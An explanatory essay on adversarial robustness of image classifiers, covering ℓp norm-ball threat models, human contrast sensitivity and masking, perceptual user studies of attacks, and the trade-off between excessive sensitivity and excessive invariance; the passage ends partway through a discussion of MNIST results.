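# Should robust vision models match human sensitivity to image features? Human perception, context and the fixed norm ball

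## Robustness, threat models and three meanings of matching people

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "container ship". In the early 2010s researchers found that a classifier with excellent test scores could change its answer after an alteration too faint for people to see. They have since spent more than a decade building classifiers that resist such alterations. Most of that work measures an alteration by how much the pixel values change, regardless of where in the picture they change or whether anyone would notice.

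People's sensitivity to a change in an image depends on what the change affects. A change to the grain of a gravel path can go unnoticed, while a change of the same numerical size to the outline of a handwritten digit can turn a 5 into a 6. Some researchers therefore want robustness to follow human sensitivity, so that a model tolerates and responds to the same changes as people do. Others defend the fixed pixel measure. Judging between these views requires a few exact definitions, and care with the phrase "match human sensitivity", which covers at least three different demands.

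### Images, perturbations and adversarial examples

To a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use the common convention that each number lies between 0 (off) and 1 (full intensity). A grey pixel takes one number, and a colour pixel takes three, for red, green and blue. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a vector x of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers give the size of a change to an image as a fraction like 8/255, meaning eight steps on the stored scale.

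The classifier f turns x into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. A perturbation δ is another list of 3,072 numbers, added to the image to get x + δ. The true label y is the correct class. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) defines the true label as the verdict of an oracle, meaning human experts or an accurate physical measurement, and explicitly not the average person. For ordinary photographs, the true label is usually a human judgement.

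An adversarial example is an altered image x + δ that is close to x and still deserves the label y, but that the classifier gets wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible perturbation, if chosen deliberately, could change a network's prediction arbitrarily. The researchers had expected the reverse, on the grounds that a small perturbation cannot change what object an image shows. (Sometimes it can, depending on what counts as small.)

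Such small changes are effective mainly because the attacker chooses them deliberately, as a linear model shows. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, with every weight equal to plus or minus 0.1. An attacker who may move each value by 8/255, about 0.031, moves each one in whichever direction raises the score. This raises the score by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.031, or about 9.6. With random directions, the gains and losses mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.17. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general result that the worst-case change in a linear score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Deep networks are not linear, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that they behave linearly enough for this to be the main cause of their vulnerability, and derived a fast attack from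 the idea.

### Three ways to measure a change

"Close to x" needs a number. The usual choice is an ℓp norm, which for most p is

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p).

Three versions are the most common. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, so a limit on it lets an attacker alter every value in the picture as long as no value changes by more than that limit. The ℓ0 measure (not strictly a norm) is the number of entries that changed, however large each change is. Carlini and Wagner count pixels rather than colour values, so a pixel with all three colours altered counts once.

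One change to a CIFAR-10 image might shift all 3,072 values by 8/255, while another might turn a single black pixel white, changing three values from 0 to 1.

| Change | Pixels altered (ℓ0) | ℓ2 length | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value shifted by 8/255 | 1,024 | √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 1 |

The white dot and the faint shift are practically the same size by ℓ2. The dot is about 32 times larger by ℓ∞, while the shift is 1,024 times larger by ℓ0. Each norm defines "small" differently, so a defence built for one norm doesn't guarantee protection against changes that are small only under another. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that altering one pixel was enough to push 68.36% of the natural test images in a version of CIFAR-10 into at least one wrong class. Large one-pixel changes of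 this kind exceed an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

All three ℓp measures also stay the same if the entries of δ move to different pixels or change sign. An even brightening by 8/255, a speckle of plus and minus 8/255, and a pattern that an attacker has tuned against one network all count as equally large. Borji objects that the norms treat every pixel alike, although pixels on edges and salient regions matter more to people. Carlini and Wagner, who use the norms, acknowledged that "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity". A decade later, Zhao's monograph makes the same concession for ℓ∞ and ℓ2, but adds that each at least gives an explicit specification.

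### Threat models, robust accuracy and adversarial training

A threat model specifies which perturbations a model must withstand. It usually consists of a norm and a limit ε. The set of all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε is called the norm ball. It is the same for every image, which makes it easy to compute with.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by one common test, takes its standard limits from the literature. It sets ε at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, the even shift from the table just fits the ℓ∞ ball, but the white dot does not, and neither fits the ℓ2 ball. Within the ℓ2 ball, an attacker can shift the whole picture by only 2.3 steps out of 255, or change a single pixel by about 74 steps in each colour.

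Croce and colleagues explain that researchers choose these limits so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. Even the supposedly perception-free definition therefore depends on human judgement, but only to set a single number for the whole dataset.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the threat model. Nobody can check every point in a 3,072-dimensional ball, and for norm balls the exact calculation is NP-hard (no known method stays fast as the problem grows) even for networks with a single layer. Evaluators instead run strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This figure is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed where these failed. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced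 the usual tool, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no manual tuning. Different attacks succeed on different images, so AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

A network can have high ordinary accuracy and no robust accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) tested a standard network that classified 94.78% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0% when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255. Defences have closed much of this gap. Among the 186 robust models that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took from RobustBench, the most robust on the same test reached 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack. It therefore still misclassified about a quarter of the images, either unaltered or after a change within that limit.

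Most of the successful defences rest on adversarial training, which means training a model on perturbed images chosen to make it fail. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the version that became standard, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

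Here θ is the network's adjustable weights, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the right label. In practice, the training program searches for the inner maximum with an attack. It starts from a point in the ball around x and calculates, for each pixel value, which direction raises the loss. It moves every value a small step that way, pulls any value that has left the ball back to the boundary, and repeats. In the outer step, the program adjusts θ to lower the loss on the resulting image.

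The allowed set in the formula does not have to be a norm ball. Mądry and colleagues wrote that they choose the set so that it captures "perceptual similarity between images". They considered the ℓ∞ ball a natural starting point and called fuller notions of similarity an important direction for future research. The ball therefore began as a stand-in for human perception, and the dispute is partly about whether to replace it with a closer approximation.

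### What "matching people" could mean

Closer in which respect, though? The phrase "match human sensitivity" runs together three demands on a model:

- (a) Same answers: give the answer that people give.
- (b) Ignore the invisible: never change the answer because of a difference that people cannot see.
- (c) Same reliance: depend on the same features and regions of the picture as people do, and to the same degree.

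On a single picture, a classifier can meet the demands for same answers and for ignoring the invisible, yet completely fail same reliance. Suppose a 32 by 32 photograph shows a container ship, with sea filling the lower half. A crude classifier averages the blue values of the 512 pixels in that half and returns "ship" whenever the average exceeds 0.5. If the average here is 0.6, the classifier returns "ship", as people would. It is also provably robust on this picture, because if no value can move by more than 0.031, the average can't either, and so it stays above 0.56. To change the answer, an attacker would have to darken the blue of half the picture by about 26 steps out of 255 on average, which a viewer would very likely see. But the classifier fails same reliance because the ship plays no part in its decision, and it would still return "ship" if the ship were painted out.

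The opposite failure can occur with the same photograph. A network could rely on the hull and the stacked containers, the same regions a person would point to, but use only the finest pixel detail within them. It would score as humanlike in a comparison of regions, yet an invisible pattern added to the hull could still change its answer to "truck".

Real networks show milder forms of the crude classifier's fault. According to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), networks with human-level accuracy often reach it by using backgrounds, watermarks and overall image statistics that matter less to people. The fault shows when cues conflict. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* describes a picture of a cat's shape filled in with elephant skin, which many networks, unlike people, label "elephant".

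Same reliance is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody can directly observe what a person's recognition depends on. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used maps from ClickMe, an online game in which a player uncovers the parts of an image that seem most useful while a network tries to name the object from those parts alone. The researchers measured a pixel's importance to people by how often players picked it, and its importance to a network by how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in it. They then compared the two rankings and scaled the result by how well people agree with one another. The most accurate of their 84 networks, at 85.8% on ImageNet, scored only 22% on this scale. Both maps are approximations, because players pick what they believe matters, and measuring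 the response to tiny changes is only one way to locate what a network uses.

The demands are not fully independent. A model that gave the human answer on every possible image would also ignore changes people cannot see, because people give the same answer to two pictures they cannot tell apart. Borji makes essentially this argument for a model that robustly predicts the true label. But the argument requires the right answer on every possible image, not just on test photographs. The network with 94.78% accuracy and no robustness classified nearly all the test photographs correctly but failed on images very close to them. Stability does not guarantee right answers either. A classifier that returns "ship" for everything is perfectly stable, and Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found that robust ImageNet classifiers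 agreed with people only about as often as chance on images designed to make the models disagree.

Giving the same answers as people does not establish that a model relies on the same features either. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that always return the same list but work by different steps. They also show that equal accuracy proves little. Two observers who are each right on 90% of images, and who err independently, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them by chance. Geirhos and colleagues therefore count only the agreement beyond chance, and they found very little of it between people and standard networks. Even a high score on this measure would be necessary but not sufficient evidence of a shared method. For example, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations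 from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, fitted several networks to predict how authentic people judge an image to be, and one family, VGG, succeeded mainly by tracking image quality.

The reverse inference, from different answers to different features, is just as unsafe. Firestone points out that human vision is sharp and coloured at the centre of gaze but blurry and nearly colour-blind towards the edge, while a network may receive the whole picture at uniform resolution. A person and a network could therefore rely on the same features and still answer differently, because they received different versions of the same photograph.

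## How visible a change is depends on where it falls

Designers can build a model to ignore invisible changes only if they know which changes are invisible. How easily a person sees a change of eight steps on the stored scale depends on the brightness of the background, the fineness of the pattern, the texture around it and where the person is looking. Designers therefore cannot use a fixed limit of 8/255 to identify the invisible changes in every part of every picture.

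### Background brightness and fineness of detail

According to Weber's law, the smallest difference in light a person can notice is a roughly fixed fraction of the light already there. This can be written as ΔL / L = k, where L is the luminance of the background (the light it sends to the eye), ΔL is the just noticeable difference and k is a constant. The law is fairly accurate across a broad range of ordinary brightness but breaks down in very dim light.

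A display converts each grey level v in an image file to a luminance by raising it to a power, called gamma. With a typical gamma of 2.2, the luminance is proportional to (v/255)^2.2. Adding 8 grey levels to a background of 40 multiplies the luminance by (48/40)^2.2 ≈ 1.49, a rise of 49%. Adding 8 levels to a background of 200 multiplies it by (208/200)^2.2 ≈ 1.09, a rise of 9%. The two changes are the same size under every ℓp norm. The bright patch gains about six times as much light as the dark one, but its relative increase is less than a fifth as large, so by Weber's law its change is harder to see.

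Vision scientists study fineness with gratings, patterns of light and dark stripes that shade smoothly into each other. A grating's contrast is half the difference between its lightest and darkest luminance, divided by the average. Its spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in one degree of visual angle. One degree covers about a centimetre on a screen 60 cm away. The lowest contrast an observer can detect is the threshold, and contrast sensitivity is its reciprocal. In *Contrast masking in human vision* (Legge and Foley, 1980), the three observers could detect a wide grating of 2 cycles per degree at a contrast of about 0.3%, a sensitivity of over 300.

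The contrast sensitivity function gives sensitivity at each frequency. It peaks at middling frequencies and falls off on both sides. *Quality Index for Stereoscopic Images by Separately Evaluating Adding and Subtracting* uses the approximation

H(ω) = (0.31 + 0.69ω) × e^(−0.29ω),

where ω is the frequency in cycles per degree. This curve peaks at about 3 cycles per degree.

Suppose a screen has pixels a quarter of a millimetre wide and the viewer sits 60 cm away, so one degree spans about 42 pixels. An attacker adds vertical stripes to a plain grey picture by raising or lowering every pixel by 8 steps. Stripes seven pixels wide give 3 cycles per degree, at the top of the curve. Stripes one pixel wide give 21 cycles per degree, where sensitivity is about thirty times lower according to the formula. The two patterns are the same size by ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. If the viewer leans in to 30 cm, the frequency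 of the fine stripes halves and sensitivity to them rises about tenfold, although the image file is unchanged.

### Noise in the sky and noise in the grass

Photographs rarely have a plain grey background, so most changes land on an existing pattern that can hide them. Vision scientists call this masking.

Legge and Foley measured how a masking grating affects an observer's ability to detect a second, faint grating, the signal. They showed the observer two 200-millisecond exposures. Both contained the mask, but only one contained the signal, and the observer had to say which. The signal's contrast fell after three correct answers and rose after one wrong answer, so it settled near the level at which the observer was right 79% of the time. The signal's spatial frequency was always 2 cycles per degree. The mask had one of seven frequencies, from 1 to 4 cycles per degree, and one of eleven contrasts,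 from 0.05% to 51.2%.

Once the mask's contrast C exceeded about 3%, the signal's threshold followed a simple rule at every mask frequency f:

threshold = [k(f) × C]^0.62.

A mask sixteen times stronger therefore raises the threshold about 5.6 times. If Weber's law held for contrast as it does for brightness, the exponent would be 1 and the threshold would rise sixteen times. The factor k(f) was largest when mask and signal had the same frequency. At equal contrast, the threshold with such a mask was about three times the threshold with a mask whose stripes were twice as wide. Very weak masks made the signal slightly easier to detect.

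Wilson, McFarlane and Phillips (1983) put the size of masking effects at up to five or ten times the unmasked threshold. (A related technique, critical-band masking, uses noise of chosen fineness to find which detail people need for recognition.)

Suppose we add the same speckle of plus and minus 8 steps to the whole of a photograph with clear sky above and grass below. The sky has almost no pattern, so the speckle only has to exceed the unmasked threshold to be visible there. The grass already has strong contrast at about the same fineness, so its threshold may be several times higher, and speckle that is visible in the sky can be invisible in the grass. Weber's law has the opposite effect here, making the speckle harder to see in the sky, because the sky is usually brighter and 8 steps are a smaller fraction of its light. But masking can easily be the larger effect.

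Applying results from gratings to grass is an extrapolation. *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images*, which used photographs of objects as backgrounds for a detection task, warns that the visual system probably handles objects and textures differently, but it reports no systematic comparison of the two. *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* provides some direct evidence that content matters. Participants tried to spot a small patch of a photograph that a computer had scrambled into texture, and how well they did depended on whether the patch covered a scene-like region or one that was already texture.

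Those patches lay six degrees from where the viewer was looking, which also matters because vision gets coarser away from the point of fixation. *What is visible across the visual field?* built this loss into a model of contrast sensitivity and applied it to 100 colourful photographs to estimate how much of a scene a typical observer can see. Masking also spreads over an area in this outer region. In *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing*, thresholds at 5 and 10 degrees from fixation rose as the mask grew larger, then levelled off. A viewer with time to look around can look directly at any part of the picture, so they might miss a change in the corner at a glance but see it easily after ten seconds.

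### Strengthening a change until someone notices

Another norm, or a more sophisticated formula, might still track visibility well enough for practical use. An experimenter can test this without knowing the right limit ε. They gradually strengthen one kind of change to a photograph until a person only just notices it, then do the same to the original photograph with another kind of change. If a distance measure matches human vision, the two altered pictures are equally far from the original.

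Sen, Zhu and colleagues ran this test in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) and published a revised account as *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (2020). They were partly motivated by a survey of 32 papers on attacks, which found that 27 used pixel norms and that half of those 27 did so because other papers had.

The researchers used three 299-by-299-pixel photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and ten kinds of change. Eight were artificial, such as altering the red value of a single pixel, 288 scattered red values, a central square or the whole picture. The other two followed the directions of standard attacks on the classifier Inception V3. Each press of an arrow key made the change a little stronger, and participants submitted the picture when it first looked different from the original. They could step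 back to see the original again. The researchers recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed four attention checks, in which heavy noise appeared suddenly at step 20.

The results of Sen and colleagues rule out every ℓp norm as a measure of how visible a change is. If an attacker changes s values by a steps each, the norm of the change is a × s^(1/p). If the norm determined visibility, two changes with the same s would become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is. On the cat photograph, they changed 288 red values either around the eyes or at scattered points. The median participant noticed the change around the eyes at 37 steps and the scattered one at 62. On the panda, people noticed a change to a 101 by 101 square at 6 steps and the same change to the entire picture at 9.5, the reverse of what any ℓp norm predicts. The researchers suspect that people noticed the edge of the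 square.

They also tried three measures outside the ℓp family. Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one picture's distribution of values into the other's. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and was designed to judge losses from image compression. The deep embedding measure is the distance between the two pictures in the last hidden layer of Inception V3. In the revised account, each measure's score is its largest just-noticeable distance across the ten kinds of change divided by its smallest, so a perfect measure would score 1.

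| Measure | Panda | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm | 73,853 | 46,460 |
| ℓ2 norm | 142.6 | 89.7 |
| ℓ3 norm | 17.8 | 11.2 |
| ℓ∞ norm | 14 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 42,919 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 11,786 |
| Deep embedding (ℓ2) | 512 | 381 |

The five-figure ratios are due in large part to the single-pixel changes, which are tiny by any measure that adds up differences over a whole picture. These changes are an extreme case, and about half the participants never saw them, even at 128 steps. But ℓ∞, the norm that most attacks use, doesn't add up differences, and it is still off by a factor of 14.

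The usual limit of 8 steps therefore excludes some changes that people can't see and allows some that they can. When the researchers changed a small rectangle in the middle of the cat photograph, people noticed only at 35 steps, but Inception V3 had already switched its answer to "lynx" at 20. An attacker could fool the network with an invisible change more than twice the limit. When the researchers followed the fast attack of Goodfellow and colleagues on the panda, people noticed at 4 steps, half the limit.

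Three photographs are enough to refute the claim that a measure fits human vision on every picture, but too few to rank the measures reliably. The ℓ3 norm came closest to fitting human vision when judged by the spread of the just-noticeable distances, though no theory had predicted this. The deep embedding failed because it gave very different distances to changes that were all just noticeable. On the macaw, the median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots but 13.6 for one of the attacks. An attack pushes the network's internal representation as far as it can, so a distance measured in that representation grows large well before people see anything.

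Formulas have done better in other studies. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) collected human ratings of attacked images and also found ℓp norms unsuitable, but judged image-quality metrics a solid alternative. Part of the disagreement may be because Sen and colleagues used lone pixels and sharp-edged boxes, which are unlike the compression damage SSIM was designed to measure. Newer measures such as LPIPS and DreamSim are trained on human judgements of similarity, and *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS distance correlated well with how often people spotted an attack.

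### Whether people still name the same object

People usually notice a change to a picture long before it alters what they think the picture shows. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested the coarser effect, whether a change alters what people think the picture shows. They argue that closeness in an ℓp norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

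Two images can look alike even when the distance between their pixel values is large, and no experiment is needed to show this. A small photograph looks nearly the same after a slight shift or rotation, but almost every pixel now holds its neighbour's value. In two such examples from earlier work, a network classified a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck after the change. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed in each image, and the ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83, compared with the limit of 0.5 that is now standard for CIFAR-10.

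To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, one per norm, with 399 participants in total. Each participant saw 25 small pictures and picked one of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw pictures altered by about the same amount but in a way meant to mislead people as well as the network. The ℓ0 study used handwritten digits, which a team member edited by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels (about 35 of 784). The other two studies used CIFAR-10 photographs and an automated search for alterations that lowered structural similarity to the original.

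| Norm and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool networks | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, length 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, size 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Each percentage is the share of labels people got right. The digit result is the most striking because participants almost never labeled the edited digits correctly, yet were nearly as confident as the people who saw the originals.

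The photograph experiments used larger limits than researchers usually use now. An ℓ2 length of 6 is twelve times the current standard, and an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits, though they add that lower limits might also stop the ordinary attacks from working. The study therefore shows that a harmless change and a harmful one can have the same size under these norms, but not that the balls researchers use today on CIFAR-10 contain pictures that people would mislabel.

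### SCOOTER: attacks without a norm limit

If norms predict visibility so poorly, an attacker might do better to ignore them and make changes that look natural, such as recolouring a wall. Researchers call these unrestricted attacks, and papers proposing them often describe the changes as imperceptible. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) checked that claim for six such attacks.

Fazlija and colleagues define imperceptibility using ratings. People see one picture at a time and rate it from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). An attack counts as imperceptible if the average ratings of attacked and real pictures differ by no more than 0.2. A study might find no significant difference simply because it had too few participants, so they use an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the difference is within 0.2. They chose 0.2 based on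 how much the average rating for real pictures varied when they redrew random groups of 50 participants, so it is a margin for noise in the ratings, not a threshold of human vision.

After tests for colour blindness, comprehension and attention, 346 participants remained. Each rated 50 real and 50 attacked pictures, for a total of 34,600 ratings. Three of the attacks change colours, and the other three use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

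| Attack | Type | Classifier fooled | Real pictures | Attacked pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | colour | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | colour | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | colour | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | diffusion | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

The smallest gap among the six attacks is more than five times the tolerance, and the gap across all six together is 2.1 points, or about 1.7 standard deviations of the individual ratings. A seventh attack, designed to transfer from one classifier to another, had a gap of 1.0 but fooled the classifier only 3.6% of the time. The gaps are based on average ratings, so people didn't necessarily notice every modified picture. AdvPP's average rating of −0.52 is about halfway between "unsure" and "probably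 modified".

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), which introduced cAdv, had reported nearly the opposite result. Its participants saw the real and altered pictures together for three seconds and chose the altered one as more realistic 47.6% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained classifier, which probably forced cAdv into cruder changes. They also showed their participants examples of tampering beforehand, and those participants spent about six seconds or more per picture on average. Both results could be right for their own conditions.

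Fazlija and colleagues also compared the ratings with 15 image-quality metrics, including LPIPS. For each attack, they checked whether people found pictures more real when a metric scored them as closer to the original. The best metric reached a rank correlation of 0.46 on SemAdv, but no metric got above 0.17 on cAdv, AdvPP or ACA. Noisy ratings are part of the reason, as the 1,839 rated NCF pictures averaged fewer than two ratings each. But AdvPP's pictures averaged about ten each, and the best correlation there was still only 0.10, so noise can't be the whole reason. These results are much worse for LPIPS than those in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, though that study compared different attacks at several strengths, and a metric can separate strong changes from weak ones more easily than it can rank pictures from a single attack.

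### Viewing conditions, and changes that are visible but harmless

All of these thresholds depend on how people viewed the images. Sen and colleagues let people flip back to the original, which makes small differences easier to catch, and they acknowledge that a real inspector may have no original to compare. *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* raises the same objection to older detection experiments. SCOOTER hid the originals but told people to look for tampering, which few people do when they glance at a road sign. Its ratings also depended on the other pictures in the session. People who saw the subtler AdvPP and ACA images became more suspicious of the real ones and rated them 0.59 and 0.72 instead of about 0.9 to 1.0.

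Visibility also depends on the display. Legge and Foley used a calibrated screen at a fixed distance, while participants in the online studies used whatever screens they had at home. In the grey-level example, if reflected room light adds 2% of the screen's maximum luminance everywhere, the change on the dark background falls from 49% to about 23%, while the change on the bright one stays near 9%. There is also more than one threshold for noticing a change. In *Contrast affects stimulus detection in natural scenes*, Lopes, Tavares and Mendonça (2025) found that people needed less contrast to detect a brief event in a video than to recognise its shape, and that the contrast needed for detection varied with the event's timing and position.

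Even a perfect visibility threshold, fixed for one screen and one viewing time, would cover only some of the changes a classifier should withstand, because people can see a change and still recognize the object. The dog is visibly rotated but still a dog. A photograph of a lizard with an odd red tint looks altered, but anyone would still call it a lizard. A classifier that changes its answer because of the tint is wrong, whether or not the viewer notices it.

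## Why a single radius is both too small and too large

One way to make a classifier keep its answer under a visible but harmless change, like the red tint on the lizard, is to raise the limit ε until the norm ball includes that change. But the larger ball also includes changes that alter what the picture shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple is a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 19, while random noise of the same length leaves the goldfinch recognizable. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, such noise changes a typical value by about 12 steps out of 255, which a viewer might notice as grain in the smooth areas.

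The noise is a safe perturbation, meaning it leaves the true label unchanged, and the pineapple is an unsafe one. If ε is 19 or more, the ball contains both, and a model counts as robust on this photograph only if it classifies every picture in the ball as "goldfinch", including the picture of a pineapple. If ε is below 19, the ball contains neither, and a model can count as robust even if the noise changes its prediction. No value of ε includes the noise and excludes the pineapple, because whether a perturbation falls inside the ball depends only on its length.

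Any model that meets the requirement at the large radius must get the pineapple wrong. A model that meets it at the small radius may handle the noise well, but neither the training nor the test ensures that it does.

Using one radius for a whole dataset makes the problem worse. Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the length of the shortest perturbation that turns image x into a recognisable member of another class. This length varies from image to image. Covering a small bird in a wide landscape changes fewer pixels than covering a bird that fills the frame, so the landscape image has a smaller ε*(x) in ℓ2. A radius is safe for the whole dataset only if it is below the dataset's smallest ε*(x), which makes it smaller than necessary for nearly every other image.

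### Too sensitive, too invariant

Tramèr and colleagues define two kinds of failure, one for a radius that is too small and one for a radius that is too large. They assume an oracle O, in practice a group of people, that gives every image its true label or marks it as impossible to label. Both definitions start from an image x that the classifier f labels correctly and an altered image x* within ε of x.

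- x* is a sensitivity adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x). This is the ordinary kind, and the definition simply assumes that the true label has not changed.
- x* is an invariance adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x) although O(x*) is now a different class. Pictures that people find unlabelable do not count.

A classifier prone to the second kind suffers from excessive invariance. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), a workshop paper from the same group a year earlier, uses an artificial task to show that one flaw can produce both failures. The classifier has to tell which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres have the same centre, in 500 dimensions, and radii of 1 and 1.3. The paper's classifier measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and it is still almost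 100% accurate on random test points.

An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and increase the ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere. The classifier still classifies it as "inner", which is excessive invariance. An attacker can also take a point on the outer sphere and shift part of its length into the ignored coordinates while keeping it on that sphere. The classifier then changes its output to "inner", which is excessive sensitivity. Someone who tested only for sensitivity would find nothing wrong on the inner sphere.

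With the right measure of distance, a single radius could separate safe changes from unsafe ones around each image. Tramèr and colleagues call such a distance aligned with the oracle, meaning that, for every image, all images of the same class are closer to it than any image of another class. They prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If you had one, you could keep one labelled picture per class and give every new picture the label of the nearest. This would always give the right label, because the nearest kept picture would always be from the same class. Conversely, if you had a perfect classifier, you could create an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they don't.

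A perfect distance is therefore not a shortcut to a perfect classifier. The proof does not rule out an imperfect distance that beats the ℓp norms, and several researchers have tried to build one. Projected displacement, for example, takes into account a perturbation's direction as well as its length.

### Digits that people read differently and robust networks do not

Tramèr and colleagues looked for excessive invariance in trained networks using MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. Researchers commonly use ℓ∞ limits of 0.3 or 0.4 on MNIST, about ten times the CIFAR-10 limit. These large limits are feasible because the ink is nearly white and the background nearly black. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that a classifier can become very robust on MNIST just by first rounding every pixel to black or white. But within a limit of 0.4, an attacker can fade the white strokes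 to 0.6 and draw new strokes at 0.4. Rounding erases these new grey strokes, even though a person can see them.

The MNIST attack did not target any particular network. A program compared a test digit, say an 8, with training digits of other classes, after rotating, shifting, shearing and resizing them to fit as closely as possible. For the ℓ0 version, it grouped the pixels that differed between the 8 and the closest match, say a 3, into clusters and kept only those needed to make the 8 look like a 3. Successful ℓ0 attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. For the ℓ∞ version, the program moved every pixel towards the other digit as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

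Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label that differed from the original.

| Limit on the change | Success, made by program | Success, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (about 26 pixels) | 55% | – |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

(The 55% may be slightly too high. Tramèr and colleagues report 55 changed digits, 34 unchanged and 18 without agreement, which makes 107 out of 100. Jacobsen and colleagues had given the first number as 48, which adds up.)

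At a limit of 0.4, a person with an image editor could turn almost any digit into another one while staying inside the ball. The program did much worse at the same limit, so its success rates are a poor guide to how many unsafe changes the ball contains.

The researchers then gave the successful images to several networks and checked how often each network agreed with the new human label. The table compares that agreement with ordinary robust accuracy at the same limit of 0.3. ABS and Binary-ABS are two versions of one earlier defence.

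| Network | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people on changed digits |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained | 92% | 0% |

The second column comes from only 21 images, so the undefended network's 33% represents just seven images, and it too got most of them wrong. But the results at 0.4, which come from 37 images, show the same pattern. The undefended network agreed with people on 51%, while Binary-ABS agreed on 8% despite a robust accuracy of 60%.

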